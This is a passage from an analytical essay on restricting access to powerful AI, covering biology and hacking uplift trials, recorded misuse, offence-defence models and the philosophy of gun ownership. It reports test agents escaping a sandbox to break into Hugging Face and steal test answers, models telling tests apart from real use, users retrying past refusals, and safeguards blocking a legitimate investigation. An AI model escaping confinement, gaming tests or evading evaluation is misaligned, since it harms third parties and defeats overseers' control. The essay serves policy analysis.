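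That figure is probably too high for the group as a whole, since people who chose well may also have been better at everything else. It still suggests that poor manual skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, but they tested the advice, not people following it in a laboratory.

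### Are materials, skill and patience the real obstacles?

Sceptics think that even perfect advice would leave most would-be attackers unable to carry out an attack. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that a drug-discovery AI run in reverse can design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, but also that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient. Someone would still have to make the molecules and deliver them to a target.

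The laboratory trial didn't measure how hard it is to get materials, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything. A real attacker would have to obtain supplies and equipment without attracting attention. The Amazon study included this stage, but only on paper. On this point, the sceptics have a good argument that the trials overstate what an isolated novice could do, with or without AI.

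Sceptics doubt that a chatbot can pass on what scientists call "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people find hard to write down or teach. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without. By their estimate, learning to follow a long procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

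The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But very few people in either group completed the core tasks. And if people can easily learn the basic skills from videos, AI adds little, and restricting it would not stop anyone from learning them. AI would matter most if it could replace the expert judgement that takes years to develop, for example by working out from a photograph and a description why an experiment had failed.

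Interactive coaching is supposed to offer this, which a textbook can't. The evidence so far is mixed. In the trial, 60 per cent of the AI group uploaded images for the models to examine, but participants who uploaded images more often, or used AI more in general, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them.

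*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some training may gain more from AI help than novices do, because someone with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about biological threats, some of them with access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a clearer effect among biologists with doctorate-level training, who scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. The graders did not judge any of the plans fully workable.

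If trained people do gain the most from AI, the danger depends less on lone amateurs. Amodei's argument that skilled people rarely want to kill strangers then offers some reassurance, but trained people are not a small group. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

The trial's organisers gave participants a schedule, hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. An attacker would have to persist for longer, alone and in secret.

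### Why developers tightened their safeguards in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter safety designation than it had used for any earlier model. Before the release, it had run a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Gupta and colleagues, the uplift from Opus 4 was 2.53-fold. Zhang and colleagues cite the trial as one reason for the new designation, but note that uplift studies up to then had extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 participants. With so few people, one unusually good or bad plan can change the result considerably.

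Anthropic and other developers added safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that their models would give meaningful help with building a weapon. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a model would enable a novice to build one, which Anthropic did not say of Opus 4. Unnecessary safeguards block some legitimate research, while missing safeguards could contribute to many deaths, so it makes sense to act before the evidence is conclusive. But the decision to add safeguards should not count as further evidence that the danger is real.

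Gupta and colleagues write that OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier evaluations of their own models relied on qualitative judgement, without control groups, random assignment or thresholds set in advance. But OpenAI's 2024 trial did have a randomly assigned control group. Gupta and colleagues also cite a review that found no developer's report on a model met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. A company that runs its own test chooses the threshold, the participants and how much to publish. It has a commercial interest in finding that its model is safe enough to sell, and may also want people to think the model is formidable.

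Amazon is a developer too, so its study is open to the same objection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund even the laboratory trial, although Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release, and making the tests independent would not solve this.

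### Hacking

A hacker needs no laboratory, so good advice from an AI leaves less work to do before an attack is ready, and an AI agent can do some of that work itself. But in the one large trial, AI helped less than one might expect. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which was run for Britain's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. It had 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools. They attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, and nearly everyone failed the harder ones, with or without AI. Most differences in completion between the two groups were not statistically significant.

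On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. This reverses the pattern in OpenAI's biology trial, perhaps because a model can write a working program for a novice but can't do a novice's laboratory work. Novices gained most at the beginning of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. If so, AI may give attackers a little of the patience that sceptics expect them to lack. But half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those people needed at least three further attempts.

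The models in that trial, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were soon out of date. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what it called a leap in hacking ability, and OpenAI now rates its newest models "Critical" for cybersecurity. These are the companies' own judgements of what their models can do, and they don't measure how much the models would help a novice. But a user's skill should matter less as models become able to carry out more of an attack on their own.

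### Misuse on record

Criminals and governments already use AI for hacking. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence of this from AI companies' own security analyses. Anthropic published three of the best-known cases in 2025, involving attackers with quite different levels of skill.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort them. One person did what might once have taken a team. The criminal evidently knew how to direct an attack, but it is hard to tell how much they could have done without AI.

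The same report contains the clearest example of AI adding to what someone with little skill can do. This person offered other criminals ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or repaired its essential parts without Claude.

In the third case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group used Claude to attack about 30 targets and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attackers were professionals, so they mainly gained speed and scale. Claude also made up some login details and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its work.

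The biological cases also involve trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure of five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying research. These cases are consistent with the idea that trained people are better placed to misuse AI, but they provide little evidence about amateurs.

The record is also skewed toward misuse that companies can detect on their own services, since they can't see what people do with downloaded models. A list of cases also can't show what the attackers would have done without AI. The ransomware seller is a strong case because Anthropic could see how much this person depended on the model, not because the software was unusually destructive.

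### From measured uplift to mass harm

Nobody can ethically run a trial of whether AI enables novices to kill thousands of people, so estimates of that danger have to extrapolate from smaller tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* includes one such extrapolation. Forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain. A fivefold uplift is also well above the 2025 trial's upper limit of 2.62, so the forecast depends on models having improved a great deal since then.

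In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks between 2025 and 2030 above 10 per cent, even assuming practical countermeasures. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. The estimate also includes attacks by states, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from private individuals alone.

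The evidence for the premise is therefore stronger for some harms than for others. Trials show that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, and real cases show that it helps criminals and spies break into computers. The claim that a novice with AI could produce a dangerous pathogen is still an extrapolation, mainly from the better advice that newer models give. The most direct test would be to repeat the laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 and include some trained biologists among the participants.

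## Would wide access help defenders as much as attackers?

Wide access to powerful AI would also help people who secure computers, screen orders for dangerous materials and develop vaccines. If it helped them enough, most of the additional attacks would fail and there would be much less reason to restrict access. The third premise of the argument for restriction is that defences would not stop enough of the attacks.

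Researchers discuss this question in terms of the offence-defence balance. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines this as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. One common measure compares spending. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, which favours the defender. Each kind of attack has its own balance, so AI could favour defenders in one field and attackers in another. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several rival measures, including the extent of the damage and the difficulty of the attack, and suggests that looking for ways to shift the balance towards defence is more useful than settling which side it favours now.

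### What sets the balance

Cost matters most when the defender has to guard every way in and the attacker needs only one. Speed can matter as much as cost. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an intruder who must get through several layers of defence before anyone notices. The chance of at least one breach depends heavily on how fast defenders detect intruders compared with how fast intruders get through. A small change in that ratio can have the same effect as an enormous change in the number of attacks, though extra layers can make up for it. Defenders can also slow intruders down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking accounts. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

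It also matters whether a single successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that ten attacks a year would succeed without defences, and that defences have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average, one attack would then succeed every two years. That would be a very good result if the attacks were attempts to extort companies, but a catastrophe if they were releases of a pandemic virus.

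Finally, fixes differ in how many targets they protect. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of one can correct it for every user. An army has no such reason to publish a map of its land mines, because outsiders could do little to help it place them better.

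### When both sides get better tools

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more and the ratio between them stays the same. For software, they imagine a system with N hidden flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (1 − D/N),

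as long as neither side has found them all. With 100 flaws in the system, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 to use, because the two lists hardly overlap. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. After that the number falls. It is down to 9 when each side finds 90, and to zero when both find everything. More investment therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

This gives some support to people who want everyone to have better tools, but the model depends on strong assumptions. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear while the two sides search, that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts.

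Growth on both sides does not always favour defenders. If a warship fires one interceptor missile at each incoming missile and half of the interceptors hit, 5 out of 10 incoming missiles get through, or 50 out of 100. Growth on both sides only makes things worse for the ship, because interceptors would get in each other's way if it filled the air with them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, growth is sure to favour defenders in the end if they can eventually cover every line of attack and if covering one makes it safe. Growth might also favour them in some cases that do not meet these conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest attacks with pathogens as a subject for future work.

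### Finding and fixing flaws in software

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year in the public catalogue of such flaws by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

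Attackers exploit very few of these flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited was 1.4 per cent of the number published, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, about the same share. Garrity concludes that, for now, giving defenders access to better models is more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

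The falling share is weak evidence that people are safer, because the number of newly exploited flaws still rose by 10 per cent over the previous six months. The share fell because the number of published flaws rose faster, by 45 per cent. Publishing more flaws that nobody exploits lowers the share without making a hospital any safer. Evidence of exploitation can also take months or years to appear, as Garrity points out. Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, although the number exploited within a month of publication hardly changed.

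Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a steeper rise from Google's researchers, who count far fewer flaws as exploited than VulnCheck does. They found 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They think attackers may be using AI mainly to study patches (corrections to software) and the announcements that come with them. An attacker can locate a flaw by comparing the old version of a program with the patched one, then target anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Although everyone can get the patch, its release can make people who are slow to install it less safe in the short run.

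Many of the flaws that AI finds have not been fixed. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 findings to the people who maintain the programs. They had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, about 12 per cent of those reported. The figures are approximate. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), some totals fell in November because the company had counted duplicates and findings that it later withdrew, and VulnCheck has found many discrepancies in the published data. Maintainers will also fix more of the reported flaws in time, but the backlog is large and undermines the assumption in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it.

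The table shows how much that assumption matters. It uses the same 100 imaginary flaws and applies the 12 per cent figure to everything the defenders find.

| Flaws each side finds (out of 100) | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix 12% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

In this version of the model, if defenders fix only 12 per cent of the flaws they find, better tools for both sides help the attacker, however good the tools get. The attacker's advantage starts to shrink only if defenders fix more than half. Whether wide access to AI makes software safer therefore depends more on writing, testing and installing fixes than on finding flaws.

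Large companies are managing this better than most. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A school or small hospital may have nobody to install patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, points out that defenders gain an advantage only if they invest in defence.

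The history of software security suggests that defenders can catch up when everyone has the same tools, but a lot of people may get hurt first. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan point out that free automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools too, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and software became more secure. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

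### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that let them run their own code on one of its machines. Over a weekend they collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal systems. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts helped staff notice the intrusion.

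The staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models from commercial providers, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face did not name the providers that blocked its requests.

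When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their safeguards reduced to measure their maximum ability. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software there, used it to get out, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

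The programmer Simon Willison calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software. It is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders when they urgently need help. The refusals affected the investigation, though, not the detection of the attack, and Hugging Face had an alternative available. The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. This is another way to address the problem, but a company that applies during an attack may get permission too late.

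The case is weaker evidence for giving the best models to everyone. GLM-5.2 was good enough for reading logs, even though the models OpenAI's agents used included an unreleased prototype. Restricting public access would not have prevented the attack, because it came from a developer's own test. But a rule strict enough to remove models like GLM-5.2 from general use would have left Hugging Face without the tool that worked, unless someone had approved the company in advance.

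### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a large group of companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Most of it concerns competition and the economy, but the signatories also argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They say open models let many teams find and fix flaws, but acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after releasing them.

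In a reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei agreed with much of the letter and denied wanting to ban open-weight models, but he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely". In biology, he wrote, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants developers to test models before release to find out which side they help.

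Both sides have a commercial interest, since many of the signatories build or use open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But they disagree less than they seem to. The letter's argument about defenders concerns hacking and Amodei's example is a disease, so each could be right about their own field. Neither gives data on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and pre-release testing would struggle to provide it, because a laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice grow a virus but not how quickly a country would vaccinate its people.

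### Defence against a disease

An engineered virus would favour the attacker more than a flaw in software does. It copies itself, so the attacker has to succeed only once. If infections doubled every week and nothing slowed them, one case would become about a million in 20 weeks. Defenders would have to develop a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture billions of doses and persuade the public to take them. Amodei compares this effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines in less than a year, which was extraordinarily fast, but making and distributing enough doses took much longer.

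AI might shorten vaccine research without speeding up the other steps much. A model can propose a vaccine in an afternoon, but a clinical trial still needs at least six months to show whether people stay protected for that long.

Some people hope that defenders will be safe as long as they have better models than attackers. This is plausible for hacking, where a stronger model could find and repair the flaws that a weaker one would exploit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that it may not hold for biology, because even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. It also warns that AI developed for defence can help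 attackers.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions for an eventual advantage to defenders are also harder to meet in biology. Software has a limited number of flaws at any one time, so defenders could in principle find them all, but nobody can prepare a vaccine for every virus someone might design. Masks, clean air and drugs that work against many viruses come closer to covering every possible attack because they do not depend on knowing the virus in advance.

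Defenders can also act before anyone is infected. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments can make it harder for an attacker to get materials and equipment. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request. Amodei's scenario assumes that widely available materials would be enough, in which case such checks would catch few attackers. The premise therefore depends in large part on how much an attacker could do with ordinary supplies, which the 2025 laboratory trial did not test.

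### Using the time before a capability spreads

The main alternative to lasting restriction is to prepare society for dangerous capabilities to become widely available. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks and that some would try. But the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly after a developer first achieves it, so she thinks that trying to contain it indefinitely would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She proposes preparing during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when a capability first appears in the best models and when it reaches models that anyone can get.

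During the buffer, governments and companies would know roughly what was coming. Toner's suggestions for defending against hacking include helping the operators of power grids and similar systems rework their security, building new abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders of synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks, and investing in universal flu vaccines and factories that can quickly scale up production. She presents these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

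Developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities, which Toner supports for limited periods. Better forecasting would also lengthen it by letting preparations start earlier. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create them.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case for resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They call restriction brittle because a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it, while improvements to hospitals and power grids would last. Many of these measures would also help against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals, so the money would not be wasted if fears about AI proved exaggerated. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement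 to controls on the models.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which gives a rough idea of how long defenders might have to prepare. That may be enough time to repair the most important programs, but it is far too little to replace old equipment in every water plant or build vaccine factories. If preparation takes three years and this buffer lasts six months, society is exposed for two and a half years. Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short or the preparations too hard, and she doesn't like the odds if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together.

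Governments may also waste the time they have. Kapoor and Narayanan think the United States invests too little in resilience because legislatures, agencies and many local bodies would all have to act, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a few companies. Their explanation also weakens their proposal, because resilience can't stop attacks if nobody funds it. Restriction has a similar problem, since a two-year delay only postpones an attack by two years if governments don't use it to prepare.

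For hacking, then, a short period of restricted access followed by wide access looks reasonable, provided organisations install the fixes. For biology, the slow defences need much more time than recent gaps between closed and open models would give them, and the third premise is considerably stronger.

### Do armed citizens deter attackers?

Some defenders of gun ownership argue that criminals hesitate to attack people who may be armed. The equivalent for AI is that nobody would dare to use a powerful model against people who had one too. An attacker may hold back for fear of being hurt or punished, or for the separate reason that the attack seems likely to fail.

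The threat of punishment deters attackers only if somebody can identify them. Hackers are harder to identify than burglars because they can attack from anywhere. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the intruders did but could not say who had sent them until OpenAI came forward. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a suggestion by the political scientist Jon Lindsay that as attacks get bigger, staying anonymous may become harder relative to tracing an attack, which would eventually favour defenders. Someone who released a virus might also be hard to identify, because the first patients might fall ill long after that person had left, and investigators might not be sure that the outbreak was deliberate.

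Punishment also does not deter someone who expects to die. The September 11 hijackers were not afraid of retaliation, and neither is a person who wants to destroy civilization and die in the process. An armed bystander might still stop a suicidal gunman by shooting him. Someone with a private AI model can sometimes stop a hacker by using it to detect an intrusion and cut it off, as Hugging Face's staff did. But the model cannot stop an infection that is already spreading from person to person. It would help only if somebody had used one earlier to produce better vaccines, masks or screening, and most of that work is done by laboratories, manufacturers and health agencies rather than by individuals defending themselves.

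## When is a weapon too dangerous for private hands?

Almost everyone who defends a right to own guns also accepts a ban on private nuclear weapons, so they must draw a line somewhere between the two. Comparing powerful AI to weapons is only useful if we know the reason for that line. It might be how many people a nuclear bomb can kill, what it is designed to do, or how little use an honest owner would have for one, and each reason would justify banning a different set of objects. Philosophers have mostly addressed this question in the debate over guns.

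### LaFollette's two scales

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (2000) complains in *Gun Control* that people treat the subject as a choice between being for it and against it. He separates two scales. One runs from abolishing no guns to abolishing all of them. The other measures how heavily the state restricts the guns that remain, including who may own them and how owners must buy, store and carry them. A country could ban most guns and barely regulate the rest, or permit nearly every kind but impose strict conditions on owners. Abolition corresponds to prohibition, and many of the restrictions amount to licensing.

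How far the state may go on either scale depends partly on what kind of right people have to a weapon. LaFollette calls a right fundamental if it does not derive from another right and it protects a fundamental interest, meaning one that affects anyone's chance of living a good life, whatever they want. Free speech qualifies, and he considers it part of a good life as well as a means to one. A gun kept for self-defence is only a means. If every means to a fundamental interest were a fundamental right, people would have a fundamental right to do most of what they do. LaFollette also requires that recognising the right not harm society, and he thinks there is evidence that widespread gun ownership does.

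He accepts that people have a weaker, derivative right to own guns. Everyone has a general right to live as they wish if they do not harm others, and this right protects activities that matter to them, such as having a pint with a friend. The state may restrict drinking only where doing so effectively protects the public, as with drunk driving. A government that wants to restrict guns therefore needs evidence of harm. It must also consider the burden of enforcing an unpopular law, which defeated America's prohibition of alcohol.

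### From butter knives to nuclear weapons

The National Rifle Association, America's main gun-rights group, has the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do". LaFollette imagines a National Nuclear Weapons Association saying the same about tactical nuclear weapons. The claim would be true in a sense, but ludicrous, because some objects let people do far more harm than others. He describes a continuum with feathers, ice cream and butter knives at one end, and live grenades, biochemical weapons and tactical nuclear weapons towards the other.

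LaFollette calls an object "inherently dangerous" if we can predict from its nature or design, without any studies, that it will cause harm. Guns qualify because people invented them for war and improve them by making them more harmful. Cars kill many people but do not qualify, because their designers try to make them safer. American deaths per mile driven had fallen by 75 per cent since the 1950s. The state has a special reason to regulate inherently dangerous objects, but LaFollette admits that for guns this might justify only a simple register.

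The idea of a weapon combines purpose and destructive power, which do not always go together. Smallpox is a natural virus with no purpose, but it would be much more worrying in private hands than a sword, which is made for killing. For the most destructive objects, purpose hardly matters. The United States once planned to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives, and a device built for that job would have been no safer for an individual to own than a nuclear bomb built for war.

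### Self-defence and innocent owners

Michael Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, starts from a presumption in favour of liberty. He argues for a prima facie right to own guns, meaning one that always counts for something but can be overridden by strong enough reasons. Owning a gun does not in itself harm anyone, fatal accidents are rare, and very few of the roughly 77 million Americans who own guns intend to use them for crime. One objection is that the state can't identify in advance who will misuse a gun and so must restrict everyone. Huemer replies that this would be a reason to override the right, and does not show that there is no right. The reply is fair, but the objection could still justify a ban.

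He then argues that the right is hard to override. Suppose a killer breaks into a house where the victim keeps a gun by the bed. An accomplice takes the gun before the victim can reach it, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Huemer thinks the accomplice has done something close to murder. He considers gun confiscation comparable, because the government can predict that some former owners will die because they cannot defend themselves. Most people who believe in rights think it wrong to murder one person even to prevent several other killings. Huemer concludes that a gun ban would be wrong unless it prevented many times as many deaths as it caused.

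The philosophers Nicholas Dixon and Jeff McMahan object that the right of self-defence serves a broader interest in physical safety, so a ban that lowers everybody's risk of attack doesn't violate anyone's rights in a way that matters. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* (2019), Huemer answers that a ban would not make everybody safer. For example, a woman whose violent ex-husband outweighs her by 70 pounds is in more danger if neither of them can buy a gun. He also argues that the government isn't excused by not knowing who will suffer. A sheriff who frames an innocent person to prevent a riot does wrong even if he chooses the person by number plate, without knowing whose car it is.

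*Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (2019) accepts Huemer's answer on this point but holds that the self-defence argument probably fails anyway. One weakness is the example of the accomplice, who disarms only the victim. A ban is meant to disarm the killer too, and how bad it is depends on how often it does that.

In *Gun Control and the Regulation of Fundamental Rights*, Lance Stell (2001) uses LaFollette's own definition to argue against him that the right of self-defence is fundamental. Anyone can suffer a crippling attack or a violent death, as Thomas Hobbes emphasised, so everyone has a fundamental interest in avoiding them. For people who have no other sufficient defence, a gun is an "equalizer". LaFollette could repeat that a gun is only a means, but that is less convincing when someone has only one way to stay alive, because taking it away does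 nearly as much damage as denying the interest itself.

Other defenders rely more on liberty. LaFollette cites *The Liberal Basis of the Right to Bear Arms* (2000), by Hughes and Hunt, for the view that a commitment to individual liberty counts against restricting guns to limit harm. PhilPapers' *Gun Control*, an online guide to the literature, lists it among papers that justify gun ownership by self-defence. According to a review from the Mises Institute, Lester Hunt later pointed out that the libertarian case does not depend on self-defence, because, on that view, people may do anything that involves no violence or threat of violence, and merely owning a gun involves neither. A 2015 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians adds that even if a ban made people much safer, most owners have done nothing to justify coercing them.

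The argument from self-defence supports owning only weapons that help people defend themselves. *The Moral Right to Keep and Bear Firearms* extends it from handguns to "assault rifles", but the argument does not cover nuclear bombs, because nobody needs one to stop a burglar. The argument from innocence has no such limit, because someone who keeps a nuclear bomb in the basement and never uses it has not attacked anyone.

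### Resistance to tyranny

Samuel Wheeler (2001), in *Gun Violence and Fundamental Rights*, argues that people also need guns to resist oppression by their own government. Even if armed citizens could not win, they would make oppression harder and therefore less likely. Wheeler adds that governments, taken together, have been more violent than citizens. Stell comes closest to this argument in his history of citizenship, where he describes states that forbade Jews and free Black people to own firearms.

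In *Controlling Guns*, LaFollette (2001) replies that Wheeler's argument supports "either too much or too little". A few snipers are unlikely to stop a determined dictator with a modern army. To do that, citizens would need mortars, machine guns and howitzers, and perhaps biological and tactical nuclear weapons. LaFollette thinks most people would rather risk oppression than let everyone own these. If the aim is only to make oppression harder, very strict gun control would be compatible with it. The state could ban handguns, the least useful guns against an army, and require owners to lock up their rifles.

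In *The Right to Self-Defense Against the State*, Jasmine Straight (2022) accepts much of what LaFollette treats as absurd. She argues that civilians should be able to own fully automatic rifles because the state has them. She also sees a philosophical case for private tanks, though she allows that "utilitarian considerations" might outweigh it. She cites an estimate that the Nazi regime murdered about 21 million people. At the 2014 rate of 10,945 gun murders a year, the United States would take about 1,900 years to reach that number, so even a small reduction in the risk of such a regime would be worth a lot. But most of the Nazis' victims lived in countries whose armies had failed to keep the Germans out, so it is doubtful that private rifles would have helped them much.

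Straight replies that weaker forces have beaten great powers in the American Revolution, Vietnam, Algeria and Afghanistan. These cases show that determined fighters can outlast a foreign army, but they are weaker evidence about a domestic tyrant, who cannot withdraw to another country. The Americans, Vietnamese and Afghans also received weapons from foreign governments, so they did not rely only on weapons people already owned.

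The argument from tyranny may not extend to nuclear weapons, because a citizen who used one against the government would kill many of the people they wanted to free. They could threaten to use it, but so could an extortionist. People also disagree about who the tyrants are. A paper from the Brennan Center describes how Americans have seen tyranny in a standing army, in former Confederate rebels, in white police officers and in the federal government. The people who stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021 thought they were resisting it too. Someone who is wrong about this might kill several people with a rifle, but could destroy a street with a howitzer.

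### Three tests for where ownership ends

In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control* (2000), Walter and Matthew Block propose a limit that libertarians can accept. People may own a weapon only if they could use it purely defensively, harming only the people they aim it at. Under this test, people may own pistols, machine guns, bazookas, howitzers and fighter jets, but not nuclear bombs, because a nuclear blast almost anywhere on Earth would reach innocent people.

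Whether a weapon passes the Blocks' test depends on how crowded the surroundings are. The Blocks would let a thousand people spread evenly across Jupiter keep an atom bomb each, but would ban even pistols in a world as crowded as a full phone booth. A grenade would presumably pass in an open field and fail in a busy market, because nobody can choose where the fragments go. The Blocks see no moral difference between governments and private owners, so their test should also forbid states from keeping nuclear bombs for use on Earth.

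The test has two serious weaknesses. It depends on what an owner could do with a weapon, not on what owners are likely to do. A howitzer passes even if one owner in a thousand would shell a town. The Blocks also exempt anything that is not a weapon, including aircraft, nuclear power stations and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses. They admit that nobody could confine the damage from an exploding power station either. Whether individuals could own a dual-use object would then depend almost entirely on whether people call it a weapon.

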